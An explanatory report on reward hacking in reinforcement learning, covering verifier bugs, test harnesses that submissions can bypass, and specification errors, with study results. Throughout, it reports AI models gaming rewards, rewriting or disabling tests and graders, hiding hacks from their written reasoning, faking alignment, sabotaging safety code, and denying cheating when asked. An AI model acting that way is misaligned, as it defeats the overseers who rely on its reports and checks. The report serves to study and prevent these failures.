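To study the effect of systematic verifier errors, Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced chosen errors into a correct verifier. In one set of experiments, it accepted any response that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, 85.6% of answers were correct at the end of training with the sound verifier. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the accepted word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python".

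Both words guaranteed full reward, but they affected the arithmetic differently because the models learned the habits that go with each word, rather than just adding it to their usual answers. A response that opens with "Certainly!" usually goes on to solve the problem, and the arithmetic stayed mostly correct. A response that mentions Python tends to contain a program, and because the model couldn't run it, the model made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, while the right answer is 79.637. Training then rewarded made-up output and discouraged careful arithmetic. Even "Certainly" did harm, because once every response contains the word, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, which gives the model no signal for improving its accuracy.

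A third trigger worked only half the time, and the model did not exploit it. A hypothetical example shows what could explain this. If honest answers are right 60% of the time and answers with the trigger are never right, a trigger that always works earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for honest answers. A trigger that works half the time earns only 0.5, which is less than honest answers earn. A weaker model that is right only 30% of the time would still gain by using it, so a model that is already good at the task is less likely to exploit an unreliable bug.

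Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy in these experiments followed the product of two quantities: how far responses with the trigger scored above the rest of their group, and how often the model produced the trigger before training. The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the loss. A trigger word that appears in 1% of a model's wrong responses adds at most one percentage point to the false-positive rate, which would seem too little to matter, but Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse in runs that began with a very low rate.

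Some systematic errors stay harmless because the policy can't learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward but did not reduce accuracy on new problems, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps.

### Cases the code does not handle

A sign error affects every response scored by the faulty code. More often, reward code works for the responses its programmer anticipated and handles others arbitrarily. Training samples so many responses that it tends to reach these unhandled cases.

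The empty response is the classic example. Suppose that a programmer wants to reward a proof if every step in it is valid:

`reward = 1.0 if all(valid(s) for s in steps) else 0.0`

In Python, `all` returns true for an empty list because the list contains no invalid step, so a response with no steps earns full reward. The written specification was surely meant to require a proof with at least one step, so this is an implementation bug. Checking that `steps` is not empty fixes it.

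Verifiers that are themselves language models have the same weakness, although the fault can't be traced to a single line of code. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained on mathematics problems against such a judge collapsed within about 170 steps in 5 of 10 runs, mostly by returning empty answers. Other researchers got a judge to approve a response consisting of a single colon. When a model was trained against a judge easily swayed by phrases that sound like the start of an argument, 94.26% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". A few lines of code in front of the judge could reject an empty answer, but a judge's other weaknesses are harder to list in advance.

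A missing branch can be harder to notice. Consider a loop that scores responses one after another:

`if answer == correct: reward = 1`
`elif answer is not None: reward = 0`

If a response contains no answer, neither line applies and `reward` keeps its value from the previous response. This can give the model an incentive to leave hard questions unanswered. Suppose the responses arrive in mixed order and the model gets 60% of all questions right but only 10% of the hard ones. Giving no answer then earns an average reward of about 0.6 on any question, six times what the model would get by trying a hard one. Cursor's discarded tool calls created a similar incentive.

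Giving an unusual case a fixed reward helps only if that reward is low enough. The 2019 OpenAI code gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in roughly the right place. The reward model's scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, so −1 was normally a penalty. But if a continuation would otherwise have scored −2, leaving out the full stop would have raised its reward by 1. This probably did little harm there, because training towards high scores makes such continuations rare, but it would matter more in a task where the model usually fails.

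#### Tolerances

Computers store most decimals inexactly, so a checker for numerical answers normally allows a small error. One checker that Gupta and Joshi discuss accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A *relative tolerance* of one part in ten thousand would produce exactly this pattern:

|answer − correct| ≤ 0.0001 × |correct|

A relative tolerance of 0.01% allows an error of 0.05 when the correct answer is 500, which is harmless if the answer is a whole number. When the correct answer is 10,000, it allows an error of 1. That would be acceptable for a distance measured in physics, but 10,001 is wrong if the problem asks for the number of ways to arrange some objects. Accepting it is an implementation bug unless the specification allowed a 0.01% error for every kind of problem.

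Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted answers close to the correct one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer because the model had learned to get close. Almost every response then earned a reward of 1, which left the model little to learn from, and its accuracy stalled below the level reached with a sound verifier. Accuracy did not collapse, since getting close to the right answer does not conflict with reaching it.

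They found that accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer could cause collapse even where accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau. This happened even though the two-sided tolerance lets through strictly more wrong answers. A likely reason is that the correct answer lies in the middle of a two-sided range, so it is still the safest place to aim. With a one-sided tolerance it lies at the edge, and a model that sometimes misses does better by aiming further inside the accepted range.

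Forgetting the absolute value in a tolerance check is an extreme sign error. The test `answer - correct < 0.01` looks reasonable and passes every correct answer, but it also passes every number below the correct one. An answer of minus a million therefore passes whenever the correct answer is higher than that.

#### Equivalent answers

Rule-based checkers more often make the opposite error and reject correct answers. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares them as text will reject one if the reference is the other. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were provably equal to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation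 caused 93.0% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

So a team can use well-tested software and still introduce a bug through its settings. Another audit found that 38.5% of the 226,000 responses a checker had rejected were correct. Ray hopes to catch failures like these, and the unhandled cases above, by *fuzzing* verifiers, which means feeding them large numbers of odd inputs before training starts.

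### Why false positives grow in training

A verifier that wrongly rejects a tenth of correct answers and one that wrongly accepts a tenth of incorrect answers have the same J (true positive rate minus false positive rate). Their effects differ during training because the policy learns to produce more of the answers that earn reward, so false positives become more common and false negatives become rarer.

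*Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out the growth of false positives for a verifier that never changes and never rejects a correct response. It divides responses into correct ones (G), hacked ones that are wrong but accepted (H), and rejected ones (N). Training raises the total share of accepted responses. Let q be the hacked share of these. For each group, let s be the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the logarithm of the group's probability rises fastest. The hacked share then grows exactly when

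(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so once hacks are common, they make further hacks more likely. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also tend to make hacked responses more likely than correct ones.

In the simplest possible case, the model chooses between just three responses, one of each kind, and has one adjustable number for each. The first term then equals −1 and the squared length equals 2, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0. Hacks gain ground if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses, and lose ground otherwise. Here is what gradient ascent does to such a model when the hacked response starts out twice as likely as the correct one:

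| Stage | Correct | Hacked | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Correct responses at their peak | 17% | 57% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Late in training | 9% | 89% | 2% | 0.98 |

The verifier gives both responses a reward of 1, and the hack becomes dominant only because it started with a higher probability. At first, reward and accuracy both rise, so training appears to be working. Then accuracy falls while reward keeps rising. If the correct response had started at 20% and the hacked one at 10%, the same process would have eliminated the hack.

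A real language model uses the same parameters for every question, so a hack doesn't necessarily need to start out more likely than the correct answer. An empty answer or a stock phrase works on every question, and earning reward on one makes it more likely on the others. Correct answers are harder to learn because they differ from question to question.

The records of the training run can't reveal this, no matter how detailed they are. They contain the questions, the responses and the verifier's verdicts, and they would be the same if every accepted response had been correct.

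#### What happens to false negatives

When a verifier wrongly rejects correct answers written in one form, the policy switches to a form that the verifier accepts, if it can. Egashira and colleagues made a verifier reject correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The model stopped using the marker, then learned normally and ended up about as accurate as a model trained with a sound verifier. When they rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to answering in Chinese.

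The Chinese answers show that false negatives can still change behaviour in unintended ways. False negatives can also reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model scored 51.82 when trained with an ordinary rule-based checker and 54.46 when the researchers repaired the false negatives. If the verifier rejects every correct answer in some area of a subject, the model has no accepted form to switch to and stops improving there.

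The two kinds of error can also combine. In the three-response example, a correct response that started at 20% would have beaten a hack that started at 10%. If a configuration bug rejects the correct response, the hack is the only response that still earns reward. A team that finds an exploit should therefore also check whether correct answers to the same questions were properly rewarded.

### A correct rule applied to the wrong text

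In all of these bugs, the code evaluates the text it receives incorrectly. A reward can also go wrong when the program applies a correct rule to the wrong text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for taking shortcuts that was meant to discourage reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning, the notes a model makes before it gives its answer.

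Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements in Google's safety report from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

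If the 26% rise fairly measures the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the model produced 126 at the end. Hacks it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80, so the penalty had mostly taught the model not to mention its hacks.

We would expect this from the incentives. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty is 0.8. If the penalty is applied to the solution, a shortcut earns only 0.2, which is less than honest work. If it is applied to the reasoning, a shortcut still earns the full point unless the model writes about it.

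In a similar Google run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since hacking often increases during training anyway.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a similar bug at Anthropic (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Because of a technical error, the reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. The effect on these models is less clear than in Google's run. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's, but doubts these accidents are the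 main reason.

Bugs of this kind are easy to miss because the penalty code can pass every test, penalizing solutions with shortcuts and not honest ones, while the code that selects its input gives it the wrong text. Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in some finished runs and checking whether the reward changes. It also suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that all 100 examples miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly have missed it.

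## Test harnesses that the tested program can bypass

A reward for writing software has a weakness because the checker has to run the submitted program, which may then be able to change its own test result. A reward for arithmetic doesn't have this weakness, because the checker only has to compare the text of the answer with the right number.

### From submission to reward

Suppose a language model has to repair a function in an existing project. A *test harness* is the software that runs tests on the submitted program and reports the results. It typically works in five steps, and the submission could influence the report at each of them:

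| Step | What the harness assumes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the project and its tests into a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer | The sandbox doesn't contain the answer | The model can reach a finished solution |
| 2. Add the submitted files | They change only the project's own code | They also change the tests or their settings |
| 3. Start a process that loads the tests and the submission | The submitted code does only what the tests ask of it | The submitted code interferes with the tests running beside it |
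| 4. Write a report of which tests passed | Only the tests determine the report | The submission alters the report |
| 5. Read the report and compute the reward | The report is plain data | The harness mistakes the submission's text for a result, or runs it as a command |

Step 5 might be a single line:

`reward = 1.0 if report.failures == 0 else 0.0`

This line has the same bug as the proof checker that rewarded an empty proof. If no test ran, the report contains no failures and the submission earns full reward. Requiring the expected number of passes would fix this bug, but a submission that can alter the report could still make it show that number.

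The written specification for such a reward is usually something like "1 point if the tests pass", which any reader would take to mean that the tests ran as written, on the submitted code, and succeeded. The reward code gives the point for a report of success, and the harness does nothing to ensure that the report is genuine. If the submission faked the report, a careful reader of the specification would give the run 0 but the reward code gives it 1, so the fault is an implementation bug.

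The environment may also be at fault, since the designers assumed that a submission couldn't reach the harness's report. If a team's written rule is "1 point if the harness reports success", the code implements it correctly and the rule is wrong. A test suite too weak to define the task is a specification error, which a secure harness doesn't fix.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. A benchmark for coding agents scores submissions in much the same way as a training reward does, so it can have the same flaws.

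They started from past incidents and sorted the causes into eight classes. They don't separate bugs from specification errors, so the third column here is an interpretation. The last column counts the benchmarks in which each class was a major flaw. Four benchmarks count twice because each had two major flaws.

| Class | Flaw | Likely kind of fault | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, or even a process | Implementation bug and environment fault | 4 |
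| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Environment fault | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs or interprets data that the agent controls | Implementation bug | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the answer sways the language model that grades it | Implementation bug | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to score | Either a bug or a specification error | 1 |
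| Gaps in evaluation logic | Something easier than the task earns full score | Either a bug or a specification error | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator accepts results that the agent can influence | Implementation bug | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | Environment fault | 0 |

SWE-bench, a widely cited coding benchmark, gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and runs tests on the agent's changes. Its evaluator accepts test results from a place where the submitted code can alter them.

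To check benchmarks without reading each one by hand, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit them. BenchJack first maps the places where the evaluator handles data that a tested model controls, then scans them for the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it builds an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, and runs it to measure the score. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions that a model would have during a real evaluation.

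BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks that cover software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixture of very different tasks, where the exploit still succeeded on every task in one part.

These scores measure what the harnesses allow. BenchJack is given the benchmark's code and told to break it, while an ordinary model is trying to do a task and may never find the flaw. A policy in training is more likely to find it because it gets many thousands of attempts.

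Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output did the most damage. At least one of them was a major flaw in six of the ten benchmarks, and exploiting either requires no knowledge of the individual task. The number of flaws in a class was a poor guide to the harm they did. BenchJack found relatively few isolation failures, but they tended to expose every task at once. Remote code execution was more common and had the most severe ratings, but it usually needed a separate exploit for each case. Prompt injection and weak string matching were among the mildest classes.

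How much a flaw can inflate the score depends on how many tasks it affects. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, for example, 40 flaws that each affect a single task can inflate the score by at most 8 percentage points, while one flaw that affects every task can raise it from 0 to 100%.

### Bugs that a patch doesn't remove

Wang and colleagues then asked a second coding agent to patch the benchmarks against the exploits. Almost every patch cut the success rate of the exploit it targeted to nearly zero. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch, only four of the patches had reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were still highly vulnerable.

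The team repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had responded well. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were hackable on any of them, and BenchJack could no longer hack WebArena or OSWorld at all. (This means that one attacker ran out of ideas, which is weaker than a proof that no exploit exists.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the flaws in the other benchmarks are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". If the agent and the evaluator run in the same process, a patch can block one way of tampering with the result, but the submission still runs in the process that produces it.

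We could reasonably call this a third kind of fault, an error of architecture. An ordinary bug, such as a flipped sign, sits in a line that someone can correct. In a harness with this problem, however, every part may do its job correctly. The process that runs the tests follows its instructions, and the line that reads the report gives 1 point for a report of success. A programmer who checks each function against its requirements will find nothing wrong, because the mistake lies in where the parts run and what each can write to.

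A faked report fits the definition of an implementation bug exactly, and that definition doesn't depend on how much work the repair takes. Adding a third term to the identity for the total error wouldn't help, because the first term already contains the whole error. It seems better to call the fault an implementation bug and record separately that fixing it requires a change to the architecture.

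From that record, the team can tell that editing the scoring function won't be enough. Whatever language the specification is in, someone has to move the scoring to a place where the submission can't write. For example, the harness could run the submission in a sandbox and send only its outputs to a separate process, which compares them with the expected answers. The submission could still return any output, but a wrong one would count as wrong. This is simple for a function that turns inputs into outputs, but harder for tests that need to inspect a program from the inside.

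Harnesses with the same class of flaw can need different repairs. The major flaw in both OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified was trust in untrusted output, but patches fixed OSWorld completely and left SWE-bench Verified exposed. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to the original designs, because the benchmarks that patches could secure already had strong isolation, deterministic scoring and reports in a strict format. A team can test whether a patch is enough by applying it and then asking someone to attack the harness again by any route. If the attacker soon succeeds, the design is probably at fault.

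### What happens when a policy trains on a weak harness

Benchmarks can show that a bypass exists, but not whether a model would learn to use it during training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach the target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one correct answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The problem, with a blank for the answer, is in one file and the check is in another, and the model can change both.

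The researchers compute two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, even if the model has tampered with the check. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. Training used only the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. In this report's terms, the true reward is the written specification and the proxy is the reward code, so a run that scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward has gained exactly 1 point from an implementation bug.

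Eight small open models were first trained directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at arithmetic, although the loophole was open to them throughout. Models trained with an exploitable harness therefore don't always learn to exploit it.

The researchers then trained the six honest models to imitate solutions by a stronger model, as is common. They used OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept only the solutions that passed the check, as many developers would, but this filter also let through faked passes. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats. After subsequent reinforcement learning, two of the six models cheated in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero. The harness bug let cheats into the imitation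 examples and then let them earn reward during reinforcement learning.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. A model that had seen them nearly always disabled the check, while a model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the problem so that the target matched an expression it could work out.

Another experiment varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate near 80% whether 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats, and the share affected only how soon the rate rose sharply. Qwen2.5-3B's rate levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the two larger shares.

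The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests, hid the rest, and asked a judge model which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The share judged to be cheats rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models couldn't disable the check here, so they wrote the visible tests' expected answers into their programs. The judge's agreement with human readers was only moderate to good, so these percentages are approximate.

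#### Penalties and cleaner examples

Removing the cheats from the examples before training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems, more than under any other remedy. Stern instructions not to touch the tests also reduced cheating, but the strictest version drove the true reward to zero.

Penalizing detected cheats also worked, and larger penalties worked better. As with the handover in *StarCraft II*, the penalty has to outweigh what the exploit gains over honest work. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheat still earns 0.75, so any model that solves fewer than three-quarters of the problems gains by cheating. Raising the penalty to 0.75 limits this to models that solve fewer than a quarter.

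Cheating was easy to detect in this environment because a program can compare the returned files with the originals. The same comparison could have fixed the bug. Khalifa and colleagues left the files editable so that they could study cheating. They recommend that developers keep the verifier separate from the solution, in a file the model can't edit.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with prompts that told the model to return the test file unchanged. When trained on the proxy, the model still quickly abandoned the arithmetic and changed the test file. Gupta and Joshi summarize a related experiment in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. The policy's early attempts to cheat failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded, and one model ended up cheating in 99.9% of cases and solving 1.2% of problems. A fall in cheating early in training is therefore weak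 evidence that the model won't cheat later.

#### Larger models

Khalifa and colleagues also describe two studies from 2025 that found test bypassing in more realistic training. In one, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained o3-mini on coding tasks with access to both the program and the test files. The model first learned to cheat openly, for example by rewriting grading scripts and overriding the functions that checked its work. Under stronger optimization pressure, it kept cheating at high rates but hid its intentions when writing out its reasoning. Something similar happened at Google when a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's reasoning.

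In the other study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They first trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then used reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training. They defined the start of hacking as the point when it succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. Around that point, bad behaviour increased on all six of their other evaluations. The model pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety research. For comparison, they ran the same environments with hacking discouraged.

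The model was given information about the cheats beforehand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would discover them unaided. It is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat. If the result holds generally, a bug in a test harness can cause harm well beyond programming, and fixing the harness after training would not undo that harm.

### How often current models cheat

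*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in 2025 by the AI evaluator METR, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. METR noted that the models disavowed such strategies when asked. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

News stories in December 2026 reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

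| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences at the extremes are too large to be due to chance, but those near the top are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is almost as high as the best Gemini 4 score. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

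The scores also cover more than test bypassing. Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. So these rates don't measure how often the models would fake a test report.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five OpenAI and Anthropic models that it had given cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), puts the rates between 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The institute's definition of cheating included searching the internet for answers and attacking systems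 outside the task, as well as probing the evaluation software.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found higher rates of cheating on another set of cybersecurity tasks. Across 22 models, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the models solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure in the prompt reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Such prompts are still a poor substitute for a secure harness, because the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more than before.

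Cheats are difficult to count because someone has to decide what each run did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method avoids relying on human readers or judge models, but it can only catch the use of planted loopholes.

#### Low cheating rates and reward-seeking

A model may also pay close attention to its grading without often cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) tested two training checkpoints from the model line that led to o3. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some checkpoints often searched for the grading script and read it.

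These figures are compatible with Gray Swan's. The o3 checkpoints are much older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the evaluations tried to bring out the behaviour, whereas Gray Swan used ordinary tasks. The newest models may have lost the tendency, or they may still have it but rarely show it when nothing in the task draws attention to a grader. A cheating rate of 0.8% fits both explanations.

Some evidence suggests that models can think about graders without writing it down. The paper cites Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which used a monitor of the model's internal activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

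## Correctly coded rewards that ask for the wrong thing

Reward code can compute exactly what the written specification requires and still train a system to do something nobody wanted, because the specification itself may be wrong. A team can have this problem even after correcting every sign error, covering every unhandled case and moving its scoring to where no submission can alter it.

### The boat race

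CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally, and about 20% higher on average than human players.

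The code paid the game's score exactly as specified, so this is a specification error.

### How large a finishing bonus would have to be

An obvious repair is to add a bonus for finishing. An invented version of the race shows how hard it is to choose the right size. Finishing the course takes 90 seconds. On the way, the boat hits a target worth 10 points every 3 seconds, and crossing the line pays a bonus B and ends the race. A lap of the lagoon takes 5 seconds and pays 30 points. The boat starts where it can do either, the first payment comes at once, and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. The two plans are then worth

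looping forever: 30 / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 612

finishing at once: 10 × (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) / (1 − 0.99³) + 0.99⁹⁰ × B ≈ 200 + 0.405B

Without a finishing bonus, looping is worth three times as much as finishing. Finishing at once is the better plan only if the bonus B exceeds about 1,017, which is more than three times the combined value of all the targets on the course. Looping for a while and then finishing is worth a weighted average of the two plans, so it is never worth more than the better one.

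A designer could prevent the looping by setting B to 2,000. But the bonus required depends on the discount factor, which is a setting of the training algorithm and not part of the game. At 0.999 per second, looping is worth about 6,012 and finishing about 287 + 0.914B, so B would have to exceed about 6,264. An engineer who raised the discount factor to that level to make the agent more far-sighted would bring the exploit back without changing the reward.

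If there is no discounting and each episode lasts at most 600 seconds, no bonus is large enough:

| Plan | Points |
|---|---|
| Finish at once | 300 + B |
| Loop for 510 seconds, then finish | 3,360 + B |
| Loop for all 600 seconds | 3,600 |

Looping before finishing earns 3,060 more points than finishing at once, whatever the size of the bonus, because both plans collect it. A bonus above 240 points only makes the boat cross the line at the last moment.

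Changing how the targets award points works better. If each target awarded points only once, the lagoon would be worth 30 points and the boat would gain nothing by staying. Points along a route are a form of *shaping*, or extra reward on the way to a goal. DeepMind (2020) notes that shaping can change the best policy unless it is a special kind called potential-based shaping.

Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the track had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. The same reward could therefore work well on one course and fail on another.

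Even a large enough bonus might not help, because a policy learns only from rewards it receives. A boat that discovers the lagoon early might never cross the line and receive the bonus. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports something similar from a small text-based boat race played by language models. The boat earns reward for entering arrow tiles, but the designers want it to complete laps, a goal the prompts did not mention. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got stuck stepping onto one arrow and back off again, even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and averaged 24.07 on the visible reward, compared with 9.43 for GPT-5-mini, so the loop was within easy reach but did not earn the most reward.

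Telling a model the goal helped only partly. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's score on a hidden measure of the intended behaviour rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when it was told the goal, but the Thinking model scored 48.42 without being told. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, the visible reward rose, but the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let the models settle on a rewarding habit before discovering the intended behaviour.

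### Why the tests all pass

A test of reward code usually states what some event should pay. A programmer who wrote tests from the specification of the invented race might produce these:

| Event | Expected reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The boat hits a target | 10 | Pass |
| The boat misses a target | 0 | Pass |
| The boat hits the same target after it reappears | 10 | Pass |
| The boat crosses the finishing line | B | Pass |

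The third test covers the exploit and passes. More tests of this kind would not help, because each one compares R_code with R_spec, and the two are equal for every possible run. The error is entirely in the difference between R_spec and R_intent, which none of the tests measures. A mathematical proof that the code follows the specification would not reveal the error either.

A test can catch the fault only if its expected result comes from somebody's judgement of the behaviour. For example, a test could require a boat that finishes in 90 seconds to get more reward than one that never finishes. The invented reward fails this test when the bonus is too small. Nobody could derive the test from the specification, which lists only the reward for each event.

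### Stand-ins for winning

OpenAI could have rewarded the boat only for finishing. Designers often avoid such rewards because an untrained agent almost never earns them. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are extremely rare. If an untrained agent won one game in a million, it would have about a 90% chance of winning none of its first 100,000 games, and training would then have nothing to reinforce.

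Researchers usually train agents to play the video game NetHack using its score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends to a new level. In a 2021 competition, according to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" in the early levels, repeatedly killing monsters instead of going deeper.

Camping can earn an agent more points than descending. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every hundred turns in an early level earn 5 points and carry a 1% risk of death. An agent that stays there will earn 5/0.01 = 500 points on average before it dies. A deeper level earns twice as many points but carries a 5% risk, so the agent would average only 10/0.05 = 200 points there. A 50-point reward for descending would not make up the difference. Camping avoids danger much as Composer's clarifying questions avoided risky edits.

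The NetHack researchers knew that the score was not the goal when they used it as the reward. This was still a specification error, but one they accepted, and agents rewarded only for winning would not have learned anything.

#### Shields that grow back

The StarCraft battles in which agents learned to hand over control to the game's built-in AI had an earlier problem. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) designed these battles, and their paper, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, states that the goal is to win as many as possible. But their default reward gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for victory. Some enemy units have shields that absorb damage before the units lose health, and the shields recover if nobody attacks for a while.

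Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by letting such enemies' shields recover and shooting them down again, instead of killing the enemies when they could. Suppose an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 health points, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for each point of damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for a victory. Killing the enemy directly earns 160, once. Sparing it lets the agent earn another 50 each time the shield recovers, so four recoveries are worth as much as a victory.

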